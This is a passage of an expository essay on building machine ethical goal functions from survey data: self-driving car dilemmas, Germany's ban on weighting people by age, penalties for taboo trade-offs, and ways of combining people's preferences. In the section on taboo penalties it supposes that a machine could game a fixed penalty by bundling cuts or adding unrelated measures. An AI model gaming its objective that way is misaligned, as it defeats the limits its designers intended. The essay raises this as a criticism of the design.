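$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{-523.9}{-919.5} = 0.43$$

Much of the improvement comes from predicting that people rarely choose to do nothing. A baseline that includes the 3.4% opt-out rate and splits the remaining answers evenly between the two actions has a log-likelihood of about −685. Against this baseline, rho-squared is only about 0.24. For the non-critical model, the same calculation lowers rho-squared from 0.46 to about 0.28. These lower figures were calculated from the published results and assume that opt-outs were equally rare in both kinds of task.

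Gros and colleagues also used cross-validation. They divided the answers into five parts, fitted the models to four and predicted the fifth, repeating this for each part. With opt-outs excluded, the models predicted the chosen action 63.8% of the time on average, ranging from 57.5% to 66.6% across the five parts, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers tested the reduced models, which have about 14 parameters, so the result does not apply directly to the full list of weights.

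The test was also easier than the one a car would face. Each fold contained 417 or 418 answers. Folds made up of whole people would contain a multiple of 24, so the researchers must have divided up individual answers instead. The models had therefore been fitted to other answers from the same people and to other people's answers to the same tasks. A list of the most popular answer to each of the 30 tasks could pass such a test without containing any moral attributes.

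That list might even have done better, because a function that makes the same prediction for everyone cannot beat the list on the answers used to compile it. Gros and colleagues separately report an accuracy of 69% to 70% for early, middle and late tasks, which they take as a sign that participants did not tire much. If the 70% refers to answers used to compile the list, the list would have been right at least that often. But a list of 30 answers is no use in a car, which will meet new situations. To test the function on those, researchers would have to leave out whole tasks and predict the answers to them.

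Disagreement between participants also limits how well any single function can predict their answers. Gros and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 if people agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree. The result was 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, two people facing the same task gave the same answer about 62% of the time, compared with 47% by chance.

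Gros and colleagues do not regard this as a fault in the data, since people have different values. They describe the function as the central tendency of a group of students and do not claim its weights are universal. They also acknowledge that people might judge a real event differently from a written scenario. Only 19% of participants thought the six attributes fully covered a vehicle's decisions, and several said they were unsure how to judge age or responsibility.

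They defend the logit model as deliberately simple. It is easy to interpret, needs less data than a mixed logit and is less likely to fit noise. They see it as a starting point to refine by using more complex models and showing people the decisions it leads to. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but the critical model is complex for only 12 tasks, and adding interactions without adding tasks would make that problem worse.

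### How many passengers for a pedestrian?

A Swedish experiment varied fewer things and measured them more precisely. In *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024), Habla, Kataria and colleagues report 12,815 decisions by 1,317 people from a broadly representative sample. A rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can continue and kill its passengers or swerve and kill pedestrians on the other side of the road. Each group had between one and five people. Respondents judged up to ten such cases as impartial spectators.

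The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions. The passengers were always adults, but the pedestrians were either adults crossing legally, adults crossing on a red light, or ten-year-old children crossing legally.

| Pedestrians | Decisions that spared them | Passengers given up per extra pedestrian saved | Passengers that balance one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing legally | 78% | 1.05 | 4.4 |
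| Adults crossing on red | 61% | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Children | 89% | 1.45 | 5.9 |

The last two columns differ because the model has a constant in favour of continuing straight ahead. In the first version, the constant is worth about 3.3 passengers. One pedestrian adds another 1.05, so the average respondent wants the car to swerve only if it carries at least five passengers. Each additional pedestrian counts about the same as one passenger.

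It is unclear whether a machine should copy this constant. Respondents may think that passengers should bear the risk because their car created the danger, or they may simply dislike a car steering into someone. Habla and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, because continuing always killed the passengers and swerving always killed the pedestrians. The answer matters because only a car without the constant would swerve to save two passengers by killing one pedestrian.

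Habla and colleagues compare the three versions by ratios, because the scale of the weights can differ between groups. Gros and colleagues compare raw weights from their critical and non-critical models, and conclude that people care more about responsibility when lives are at stake. Ratios give this conclusion some support. In the critical model, the difference between harming someone who is not responsible and harming someone who is fully responsible has about the same weight as a severe traffic violation, but in the non-critical model it has only about half the weight of such a violation.

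The Swedish data also show that a plain logit can understate the value of saving a child relative to a passenger. The mixed logit behind the ratios in the table implies that saving one more child is worth 1.45 passengers, but the plain logit that Habla and colleagues fitted to the same answers implies only 1.06. In the Dutch road experiment, switching to a mixed logit hardly changed the exchange rate between deaths and taxes. Researchers would have to fit both models to the vehicle data to see how much the choice of model matters there.

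Both experiments suggest that people give more protection to the young and to those who did not cause the danger. Because the experiments used such different samples, questions and models, this general pattern is more trustworthy than any particular weight.

Weights can also come from the people responsible for a vehicle. Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2022), in *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems*, provide a general tree of objectives, possible attributes for measuring them, and utility functions that governments, manufacturers or passengers can adapt to their own ethical views. They then use a simulation to explore how the resulting trade-offs affect driving, which helps a legislator see the consequences of a set of weights. A choice experiment helps to show whether the public shares those weights, and the weights estimated from it could be a starting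 point for the simulation.

### When the weights conflict with the law

Suppose a car must either kill a person over 80 or severely injure a 30-year-old, all else being equal. In the critical model of Gros and colleagues, the penalty for a death is 1.15 higher than for a severe injury, but the penalty for harming someone aged 20 to 49 is 1.77 higher than for harming someone over 80. The car therefore kills the older person. It would do the same to spare a child a severe injury, although by a smaller margin. The age weights have large standard errors, so a better experiment might reverse either result, but a function of this form can clearly choose to kill an old person to spare a young person a severe injury.

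Germany does not allow cars to make this trade-off. As the Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2021), the country's Autonomous Driving Act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give the highest priority to human life. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weight people by characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. According to the law firm CMS in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the Act does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. A car might therefore be allowed to compare the number of passengers with the number of pedestrians, but it could not count a child as 1.45 adults.

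The rule reflects the findings of the German ethics commission. According to the German patent office (DPMA), the commission also had the more basic objection that a decision between one life and another depends on the specific situation and cannot be standardised. This objection applies to any goal function for these cases, including one that ignores age.

Gros and colleagues acknowledge that participants often described favouring younger people as ethically problematic, but tended to favour them in the choice tasks. Only 12% said that a vehicle should never consider age. The tasks did not let participants treat the young and the old equally, so the weights do not show how many would have preferred that.

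A legislator who wants to keep the rest of the function can set the age weights to zero. This is better than leaving age out of the survey, which could distort the other weights. With these weights at zero, the car in the example injures the 30-year-old and spares the older person's life.

The German rule concerns the reasons for an action, so a red line of the kind described earlier, which only rules out actions, would not be enough. A car may hit the older of two people if that leads to less harm, but not because of that person's age. The ban therefore has to apply to the attributes in the function. Even then, age can still affect the choice indirectly, because older people are more likely to die from the same impact. A car that predicts injuries accurately and minimises them may therefore steer towards the young. Lawyers would have to decide whether that counts as weighting people by their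 physical constitution.

Habla and colleagues warn that people may be reluctant to adopt cars programmed against their preferences. This is a practical reason to take the weights seriously, but it does not show that the German rule is wrong. The rule protects people whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice, and the surveys left out the oldest people, who have the most to lose. The oldest respondents in the Swedish sample were 75, and nobody in the Dutch sample was over 54.

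## Trade-offs that people refuse or resent

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one good thing can make up for any loss of another. The weights from the Dutch road experiment imply that one more traffic death a year is acceptable if every car owner pays at least €48 less tax. Some people would dispute that figure, and others would object to trading deaths against tax at all.

Chorus and colleagues discuss an example from two legal scholars in which a government will spend up to two million euros on dikes for each life saved. The government also considers it acceptable to torture a suspected terrorist to save a life. It should therefore be willing to torture a suspect to prevent two million euros' worth of property damage. Most people reject this conclusion even if they accept both premises, but a goal function that simply adds up lives, money and torture leads to it.

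### Why a comparison can offend

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, give two reasons why people resist some trade-offs. The comparison may be hard because nobody has practice making it, or making it may itself do damage. For example, parents who name a price for their child have failed as parents, however high the price.

They trace the second reason to four kinds of relationship, each of which allows different arithmetic. Communal sharing, as in a close family, only distinguishes members from outsiders. Authority ranking puts people or duties in order. Equality matching, as among people who take turns, allows adding and subtracting. Only market pricing allows ratios, which are needed to combine unlike things into one total, so a weighted sum treats every relationship as market pricing. In one example, four people share the driving to work, and a fifth wants to join but drive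 only every eighth time because her Mercedes is more comfortable. People make similar calculations when they buy a car, but in a car pool the offer is slightly offensive.

Some psychologists distinguish sacred values, such as human life, from secular ones, such as money. Paying more tax for a shorter commute is a routine trade-off, because both values are secular. Choosing which of two patients gets a kidney is tragic, because a life is at stake on each side. Accepting more deaths in return for lower taxes is taboo, but paying higher taxes to prevent deaths is not.

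Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Chorus and colleagues describe one of his surveys, about a government that spent $100 million less on cleaning up a hazardous waste site and used the money to cut taxes and the deficit. The cheaper cleanup saved 200 lives instead of 400. Between 35% and 72% of respondents agreed with the decision, depending on the wording.

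This could cause trouble for Elands and colleagues' proposal to publish the ethical goal function, since anyone could then calculate the price of a life from its weights. Fiske and Tetlock expect openness about such trade-offs to be the least effective way for policy-makers to avoid blame.

### Adding a penalty to the weighted sum

Chorus and colleagues built this aversion into a choice model. The score of a road scheme, relative to the current situation, becomes

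$$V = \sum_m \beta_m x_m + \sum_{(m,n) \in T} \tau_{m \to n} I_{m \to n}$$

The first part is the usual weighted sum. $T$ is a list of pairs in which $m$ is sacred and $n$ is secular, and $\tau$ is the penalty for giving up some of $m$ to get more of $n$. The indicator $I$ switches the penalty on:

$$I_{m \to n} = 1 \text{ if } \beta_m x_m < 0 \text{ and } \beta_n x_n > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

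The penalty applies when the scheme makes the sacred attribute worse and the secular one better, but not when it does the reverse. It is the same size however much the attributes change. A large enough benefit can still outweigh it, so the model describes reluctance rather than absolute refusal.

With deaths and injuries on one side and tax and travel time on the other, there are four possible penalties. Chorus and colleagues could not estimate them separately. Their method had worked on 9,600 simulated answers, but they had only 1,584 real ones, and the penalties overlap. A scheme that lowers both tax and travel time but increases deaths triggers two of them at once. A version that counted the taboo trade-offs and charged the same amount for each also failed. The version that worked has a single generic penalty:

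$$V = \sum_m \beta_m x_m + \tau_G \max_{(m,n) \in T} I_{m \to n}$$

It charges a scheme once, whether the scheme contains one taboo trade-off or four.

The estimated penalty was −0.44 (standard error 0.23), equivalent to about €126 a year in car tax, but the evidence for it is weak. It is significant at the 5% level only in a one-tailed test for a negative value. The log-likelihood rose from −721.2 to −719.5, less than half the improvement that the Bayesian information criterion requires for an extra parameter.

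The scheme with 21% predicted support in the linear model contains all four taboo trade-offs, since it lowers tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths. With the new weights, its score is 1.05 + 0.57 − 1.01 − 0.69 − 0.44 = −0.52. The constant for the status quo is now 0.63, so predicted support is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.63 + 0.52}} = 24\%$$

Adding the penalty raises the predicted support because the linear model had already absorbed some of the aversion into its other estimates. With the penalty included, the constant falls from 0.93 to 0.63, the weights on injuries and deaths shrink, and those on tax and time grow. The tax that people would pay to prevent one death a year falls from €48 to €39. If the penalty were then left out, the new estimates would predict 33% support.

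Actual support was 29%, so the new prediction is closer. Across the nine schemes with a taboo trade-off, the average error falls from 3.7 to 2.7 percentage points. But the new prediction for the scheme that improved everything except serious injuries is still 10 points too high.

The penalty improves the fit more in a mixed logit, where it can vary between people. When only the constant and the penalty varied, adding the penalty improved the log-likelihood by 22 points. The penalty averaged −0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.53, which implies that about a third of people were attracted to taboo trade-offs. This is hard to believe and suggests that the penalty reflected other differences between people. When all the weights could vary, the improvement was only 6.6 points.

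Respondents also rated how difficult each choice was. They did not rate taboo trade-offs as significantly harder than other trade-offs, which is surprising if taboo trade-offs cause moral distress. Chorus and colleagues also did not test other interactions between the attributes, which might have explained the answers equally well.

### Two health experiments

Smeele and colleagues tested the model on more people. In their first experiment, 708 Dutch respondents chose between health insurance policies that differed in the monthly premium and in the number of patients who would die because of insufficient coverage. A policy that increased deaths incurred one penalty if it also lowered the premium, and another if it raised the premium by less than the alternative did.

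| | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1,000 more deaths | −0.040 | −0.027 |
| Weight of €1 more premium a month | −0.020 | −0.047 |
| Penalty: more deaths, lower premium | – | −0.946 |
| Penalty: more deaths, smaller rise in premium | – | −0.431 |
| Monthly payment to save 1,000 lives | €1.98 | €0.57 |

Adding penalties for taboo trade-offs to the model reduces the estimated payment to save 1,000 lives by more than two thirds. When respondents reject a cheap policy that leads to more deaths, the model without penalties can explain this only by a strong concern about deaths or a weak concern about money. The model with penalties can also attribute the rejection to the trade-off itself. According to this model, people would pay €20.26 a month to avoid the first kind of taboo trade-off and €9.23 to avoid the second.

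The two penalties improved the log-likelihood by 73 points, which is much stronger evidence than in the road experiment. What they measure is less clear, because every task set money against lives. Respondents who ignored the amounts and always chose the policy with fewer deaths could also have produced large penalties. Both models explain little of the variation in the answers, with a rho-squared of about 0.03 and 0.04.

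The second experiment found no such effect on average. Its 691 respondents considered raising premiums to pay for restoring lower-quality donor organs, which would affect deaths on the waiting list and patients' quality of life. The estimated penalty was close to zero and had the wrong sign (0.017, with a standard error of 0.048). The payment to save 100 lives rose only from €2.83 to €2.93 a month.

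Smeele and colleagues then used a latent class model, which sorts respondents into a few unobserved groups, each with its own weights. Only one of the four groups, with 16% of respondents, had a penalty that was even marginally significant. The researchers' rule was to set a group's penalty to zero if it came out positive and significant, because this would contradict the theory. The group results are therefore weaker evidence for the theory than they seem.

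### What the penalty would do in a goal function

Suppose a machine uses the weights from the first health experiment to recommend cuts in insurance coverage. The table shows how much a cut would have to lower the monthly premium before the machine recommended it over leaving everything unchanged.

| Extra deaths | Model without penalties | Penalty model, penalty removed | Full penalty model |
|---|---|---|---|
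| 1,000 | €2.0 | €0.6 | €20.8 |
| 10,000 | €19.8 | €5.7 | €26.0 |
| 20,000 | €39.6 | €11.4 | €31.7 |

The full penalty model is by far the strictest about small numbers of deaths. But above about 14,000 deaths, it is more permissive than the model without penalties, because most of its penalty is fixed and does not grow with the number of deaths.

A machine could also exploit the fixed charge. A cut that saves €15 and causes 5,000 deaths would fail, because it would have to save about €23 to pass. But two such cuts in one package save €30 and cause 10,000 deaths, so the package passes. The machine could avoid the charge altogether by adding an unrelated measure that prevents slightly more deaths than the cuts cause, although the government could have adopted that measure without the cuts.

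A car that drives slightly faster nearly always gives up a little safety to save time, so an indicator triggered by any loss of safety would be on for most of the journey. Chorus and colleagues suggest replacing the indicator's sudden step with a steep curve to make estimation easier. The curve would not solve this problem, and it would also apply about half the penalty to a route that saves a lot of time with no effect on safety.

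### Other ways of refusing

Some people may follow a lexicographic rule instead of weighing sacred values against secular ones. Under this rule, a person compares options on the most important attribute and considers the next one only to break a tie. The first stage of the vehicle function by Gros and colleagues is a coarse rule of this kind.

For someone with a lexicographic rule that puts deaths first, no tax cut can make up for a death, so an estimated price per life is meaningless. A car with this rule would accept any delay to avoid even the smallest additional risk of death. Most of the Dutch commuters did not follow such a rule, since only 44% supported the scheme that reduced injuries and deaths but raised tax and travel time.

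Regret models keep the trade-offs but make large weaknesses harder to compensate for. In the simplest version, an option's regret is the total amount by which it falls short of each rival on each attribute, and people choose the option with the least regret. Suppose three routes have these scores, with equal weights (the numbers are invented):

| | Safety | Speed | Sum | Regret if only A and B exist | Regret with all three |
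|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 13 |
| Route B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Route C | 0 | 10 | 10 | – | 15 |

Route A has the highest weighted sum, and without C it also has the least regret. When C becomes available, A is very slow by comparison, and B has the least regret. People may choose this way, but it is an awkward property in a machine, which would switch from A to B because of a route it would not take. With only two options, regret and the weighted sum always agree, so the Dutch road experiment could not test for regret.

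Hard constraints, such as the red lines in the 2019 framework, allow no exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied when people think an exception is justified, using the rule against jumping a queue. They analysed answers from 301 people about 25 scenarios at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In one scenario, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants to ask for another without queuing again.

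Participants' approval of queue-jumping varied gradually from one scenario to the next. If they had applied the rule against it strictly, they would have rejected every case. If they had exempted only people who did not want the queue's main service, the scenarios would have split into two groups, approved and rejected. That exemption would still send a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar to the back of the queue. Of the questions participants answered about each case, the one most closely related to their approval was how people would fare if everyone in that situation jumped the queue.

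Awad and colleagues conclude that fixed rules fail in unusual cases, and that machines that learn from examples fail when an exception is very different from anything in their training. They propose a network of conditional preferences, in which the verdict depends on the situation and on how people evaluate its effects. Their results do not rule out strict rules entirely. Participants could only answer yes or no, so gradual variation in the combined answers could come from people who each follow a strict rule of their own. Jumping a queue is also much easier to forgive than breaking a rule against killing.

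### Compromises that are consistent

If some moral demands were non-negotiable, people facing a conflict between them would choose one extreme or the other. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested this with a dilemma about war in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. A country that is certain to win can end the war sooner by bombing civilians. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if it does not bomb. Every civilian it kills saves 1.5 soldiers, so killing 4 million civilians would save them all.

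The researchers asked 1,745 American adults which combination of deaths felt morally right. Each person judged 21 scenarios twice, each time with different information about whether the soldiers had volunteered and whether the civilians had supported the war. In at least one round, 71% chose a compromise that sacrificed some but not all of the civilians.

Guzmán and colleagues then looked for contradictions, where some of a person's choices imply that one outcome is better than another and other choices imply the opposite. The 21 scenarios allowed up to 152 contradictions per person, and simulated random answers produced a median of 61. When the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war, 71% of all participants and 59% of those who compromised had no contradictions. People also gave civilians' lives more weight relative to soldiers' lives if the soldiers had volunteered,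 and less if the civilians had supported the war.

This is good evidence that people can weigh even a ban on killing bystanders against other values, but it does not support a simple weighted sum. If one civilian always counts as much as a fixed number of soldiers, the highest-scoring outcome nearly always spares either every civilian or none. To produce a compromise, the function must give each further loss on one side more weight than the last. Guzmán and colleagues fitted such a function to the average answers. In the scenario with 6 million soldiers, its best outcome spares about 2 million civilians and saves about 2.9 million soldiers.

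The dilemma was tragic rather than taboo because there were lives on both sides, so the experiment does not show that people would be equally willing to trade lives for money. Some participants also behaved as if they had an absolute rule: 14% spared every civilian in all 21 scenarios when the soldiers were conscripts, and 36% did so when the soldiers were volunteers. Their answers are consistent, so counting contradictions cannot show whether they followed a rule or gave civilian lives a very large weight.

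Choice tasks may even weaken people's moral rules, because they always present options together. Bartels (2008) found that such rules affected approval of a harmful decision when people judged it on its own. When people judged two decisions together, the total harm mattered, but whether someone caused the harm or allowed it did not. Letting people decline to answer might reveal more rules, but refusals need careful interpretation because, as *What's bad is easy* points out, people may be exercising their right not to answer, or the question may be confusing.

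### Should a machine share the aversion?

*Models of moral decision making* (Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff, 2021) describes moral choice models as an obvious candidate for giving artificial agents a moral compass. If such a model contains a taboo penalty, designers have to decide whether the agent should apply the penalty too.

The best reason to leave the penalty out is that it may measure the discomfort of making the choice rather than how bad the result is. In their 2018 article, Chorus and colleagues suggest that citizens who would hate to trade lives for lower taxes may not feel this aversion if the government makes the decision without consulting them. A machine has no such discomfort, and including the penalty could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose ending a treatment that saves five people a year would free enough money for a screening programme that saves fifty. If the two decisions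 come up separately, a machine with the penalty may refuse to end the treatment, and the money for screening will never become available.

The best reason to keep it is that refusing to put a price on something can be part of valuing it, as it is for the parents in Fiske and Tetlock's account. Citizens may reasonably want a state that does not exchange their lives for slightly lower premiums, whoever or whatever does the calculation. The argument about discomfort is also weaker for an ethical goal function, because the function is supposed to represent what a society has chosen. Citizens therefore cannot say they had no part in a taboo trade-off that a machine makes based on it.

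Keeping the weights and removing only the penalty is harder to defend than either position. The €0.57 from the first health experiment leaves out much of respondents' objection, which the model puts in the penalty. The two numbers fit the answers only in combination, so the €0.57 alone is not a purer estimate of what people would pay to save 1,000 lives. With the penalty removed, the machine would accept 10,000 deaths for a €6 cut in the monthly premium, a policy that the full model predicts only about 28% of respondents would choose over no change. A legislature that rejects the aversion should therefore decide openly how much to spend on saving a life, instead of using the €0.57.

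A machine can avoid a fixed penalty by combining policies, so a legislature that wants to keep the aversion needs a better rule. It could forbid the machine to count certain benefits, such as small savings on premiums, as reasons for accepting deaths, much as the German rule forbids cars to consider age.

Researchers could also study where the aversion comes from. Chorus and colleagues propose comparing people who answer as citizens with people who answer as policy-makers. A third group could say what they would want a machine to do. If the penalty disappeared in that group, the case for leaving it out of a machine's goal function would be much stronger.

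## Disagreement between people and ways to combine their preferences

Most of the goal functions so far use one set of weights for everyone, even where people disagree. In the vehicle experiment by Gros and colleagues, for instance, participants agreed with one another much less than researchers usually want. Anyone who turns such answers into a single function has to decide how to combine people's preferences, and the choice of method can change what the machine does.

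Suppose Carla, David and Emma share a car. A fast route scores 4 points more than a slow one on travel time and 3 points less on safety. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Weight of time | Weight of safety | Fast route minus slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| David | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Emma | 0.9 | 0.1 | +3.3 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.43 | +0.97 |

With the average weights, the car takes the fast route, although two of the three people prefer the slow one. Emma had no more weight to distribute than Carla and David, but her preference for the fast route decides the result because it is strong and they are nearly indifferent. That may be reasonable, since they lose little and she gains a lot, but only if a point means the same thing for all three.

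A majority vote avoids comparing the strength of people's preferences, but it doesn't always produce an answer. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose the car can brake, turn left or turn right, and Carla ranks the options in that order. David prefers left, then right, then braking. Emma prefers right, then braking, then left. Two of the three prefer braking to left, two prefer left to right, and two prefer right to braking. No goal function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score braking above left, left above right, and right above braking.

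### Groups of people as moral theories

Martinho and colleagues wanted a machine that takes disagreement into account, and they adapted a method from philosophy. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct can give each theory a credence, meaning a probability that it is right, and choose the action with the highest average score, weighted by credence. The philosopher William MacAskill developed this approach, and Kyle Bogosian proposed it for machines in 2017. Martinho and colleagues replaced the theories with groups of survey respondents and the credences with each group's share of the population:

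$$V(a) = \sum_t P(t) \, V_t(a)$$

Here $V_t(a)$ is the score that group $t$ gives to action $a$, and $P(t)$ is the group's share.

The researchers found the groups by fitting a latent class model to the answers from the Dutch road experiment. They choose the number of classes, and the computer estimates the size and weights of each class together.

| | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient |
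|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Tax | −2.56 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Travel time | −0.12 | −0.33 | −1.72 |
| Injuries | −0.21 | −1.92 | −0.75 |
| Deaths | −0.56 | −1.41 | −0.36 |
| Status quo constant | −0.52 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

The three classes help predict people's answers. Together they predict 27% support for the scheme that gives up safety for lower tax and shorter journeys. Actual support was 29%, and the model with one class predicts 21%.

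Differences between classes of people have little effect on what a machine would do. Martinho and colleagues compared a machine that used one class with a machine that used three, and both ranked the 16 original schemes in the same order. They then generated 5,000 random pairs of schemes, with changes anywhere between the original extremes. The two machines ranked 85 of these pairs (1.7%) differently.

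The formula explains why. Each class has a linear score, so averaging the scores is the same as averaging the weights:

$$V(a) = \sum_m \Big( \sum_t P(t)\,\beta_{mt} \Big) x_m$$

The averages are −1.20 for tax, −0.60 for time, −1.43 for injuries and −1.07 for deaths. All are 15% to 35% larger in magnitude than the weights of the one-class model, so the proportions between them are similar. Martinho and colleagues criticise averaging everyone's preferences into one profile because it may neglect marginal views, but their own method also does this when the classes are linear. The machine they call morally uncertain then has one fixed set of weights. To use the uncertainty, it would have to keep the classes separate, for example by asking a person to decide when the classes' preferences conflict strongly.

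The number of classes is also open to question. The Bayesian information criterion fell from 1,479 for one class to 1,400 for two, 1,370 for three and 1,361 for four, which favours at least four classes. Martinho and colleagues stopped at three because more classes would be hard to interpret and the fourth improved the likelihood by less than 4%. Yet they recommend using such criteria to decide how much disagreement a machine should represent. The mixed logit that Chorus and colleagues fitted to the same answers has a much lower value, about 1,245, which suggests that the commuters differ by degrees rather than forming three or four distinct groups. An analyst who needs a few classes will merge small groups into larger ones, so the marginal views that the method was supposed to protect are the most likely to disappear.

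### A share is not a probability of being right

The number of people who hold a moral view can be evidence that it is right, but the share who hold it is the wrong credence to give it. Suppose there are only two moral views, one of them is correct, and each of 99 people independently has a 60% chance of holding it. If 64 people (65%) hold one view and 35 hold the other, the odds that the larger group is right are $1.5^{29}$, or more than 100,000 to 1. If people instead have no moral insight, so that each has a 50% chance of being right, the odds stay even.

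The shares also depend on whom the researchers survey. All the respondents in the Dutch experiment were regular car commuters. A survey of cyclists would probably produce a smaller Financially-driven class, but that would not show that car tax matters less morally. This class also hardly counts as a moral theory, since tax is its only statistically significant weight. A philosopher who was unsure about ethics would be unlikely to give 14% credence to the view that only cheaper driving matters.

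The shares make more sense as a measure of how much influence each group should have, a democratic principle that does not require anyone to be right. But then the machine should give each group influence in proportion to its size, and the formula does not do that either.

### How consistent answers gain influence

Because of differences in scale, a class has more influence on the average if its members answer more consistently. For example, the Dutch scheme that lowers tax, travel time and deaths but leads to 100 more serious injuries scores +3.55 for the Financially-driven class, −0.74 for the Want-it-all's and +1.12 for the Efficient class, compared with the status quo. Multiplying each score by the class's share of people and adding the results gives +0.26, so the machine adopts the scheme even though the Want-it-all's, who make up 65% of the people, prefer the status quo. If the Want-it-all's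 had held the same views but answered with half as much random error, all their weights would double and their score would be −1.47. The total would then fall to −0.21, and the machine would reject the scheme.

The published classes differ in the total size of their attribute weights. Ignoring signs, the four weights add up to about 3.4 for the Financially-driven class, 4.6 for the Want-it-all's and 3.8 for the Efficient class. If a class's influence is its share of respondents multiplied by this total, the three classes have about 11%, 69% and 20% of the influence. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether the Want-it-all's care more about everything in the survey or simply answered more carefully.

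Researchers can put the classes on a common scale before combining them, but they must choose which scale to use. The table applies two obvious methods to the same scheme. One divides each class's score by the total size of its four weights, and the other converts the score into euros of annual car tax.

| | Share | Original score | Equal total weight | Euros of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially-driven | 0.14 | +3.55 | +1.03 | +€416 |
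| Want-it-all's | 0.65 | −0.74 | −0.16 | −€228 |
| Efficient | 0.22 | +1.12 | +0.29 | +€328 |
| Weighted total | | +0.26 | +0.10 | −€18 |
| Decision | | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |

Converting to euros reverses the decision because it reduces the influence of the people who care most about tax. The survey doesn't show which scale is correct. The equal-weight scale assumes that everyone has the same amount of concern to distribute, while the euro scale assumes that a euro matters equally to everyone, which is hard to believe when some drivers are rich and others are poor. Choosing between the scales is a decision about fairness, even if it looks like a technical step in the code.

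### Letting models vote

Voting rules need only each person's ranking, so they avoid the problem of scale. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied this idea to the Moral Machine, using 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. Their system has four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a separate set of weights for each person. In the Moral Machine, these cover 23 features of an outcome.
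3. Average all these sets of weights into a summary model.
4. When the car faces a dilemma that neither its technology nor the law resolves, apply a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model implies.

The third step is there because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Under the Copeland rule, an option scores one point for every other option it beats in a majority vote. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their summary model, such rules agree on a winner. The option with the highest average score is a winner under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Under this model, the Borda or Copeland winner also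 stays the same if losing options become unavailable.

However, these guarantees apply to the summary model, after the averaging has been done. Carla, David and Emma would vote two to one for the slow route, but their summary model ranks the fast route higher, and every rule applied to that model selects the fast route too.

This seldom mattered with the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda election among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Because both methods used the same individual models, the test shows that averaging loses little information from those models, but it doesn't show how well they represent the voters. Each model was fitted to about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 voters, models fitted to 30 choices per person picked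 the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 choices per person did so 92.4% of the time.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the individual error to cancel out in the average. They mention later work that improves the individual models by assuming everyone's weights come from a common distribution. They acknowledge that Moral Machine users may have been badly informed or may not have thought for long, and that the choice of features is contentious.

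### What happens to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging treats a minority. In their model, the population consists of two groups, everyone within a group has the same weights, and the differences between options point evenly in all directions. Each set of weights is an arrow of the same length, and the angle between two arrows determines how often they lead to the same choice:

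$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle}}{180°}$$

This also explains why Martinho and colleagues' two machines disagree so rarely. The angle between the machines' weight vectors is about 2.5 degrees, so the formula predicts that they disagree on 1.4% of random pairs, or about 70 in 5,000.

If the minority is 30% of the population, one might expect it to win 30% of the cases on which the groups disagree. Calculating the direction of the average gives less:

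| Angle between the groups | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |

The more the minority disagrees with the majority, the less influence it has. Feffer and colleagues also considered what happens if groups misreport their weights to shift the average. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that produce exactly the average it wants. A stable outcome may not exist, but whenever one does, the majority wins every disputed case. Choice tasks make this manipulation harder because respondents don't report their weights directly. However, once people know that cars will act on the results, a campaign group could still tell its members how to answer.

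Feffer and colleagues discuss random dictatorship as one alternative, in which the system draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But a person with horrifying views would sometimes be drawn, and two identical cars could behave differently in identical situations. Medians are harder to manipulate than averages. Feffer and colleagues also want people to discuss their differences rather than leave them entirely to an algorithm.

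*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) keeps the models separate and uses voting rules that aim to give groups a fair share of influence over a series of decisions. Its Moral Machine test used models of whole countries as voters, because 13 answers per person were too few to model individuals accurately. This hides minorities within a country. Fairness over a series also suits some decisions better than others. People who dislike traffic noise can accept losing one decision if they win a later one, but a crash victim gains nothing when the same group wins later.

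### Giving seats to principles

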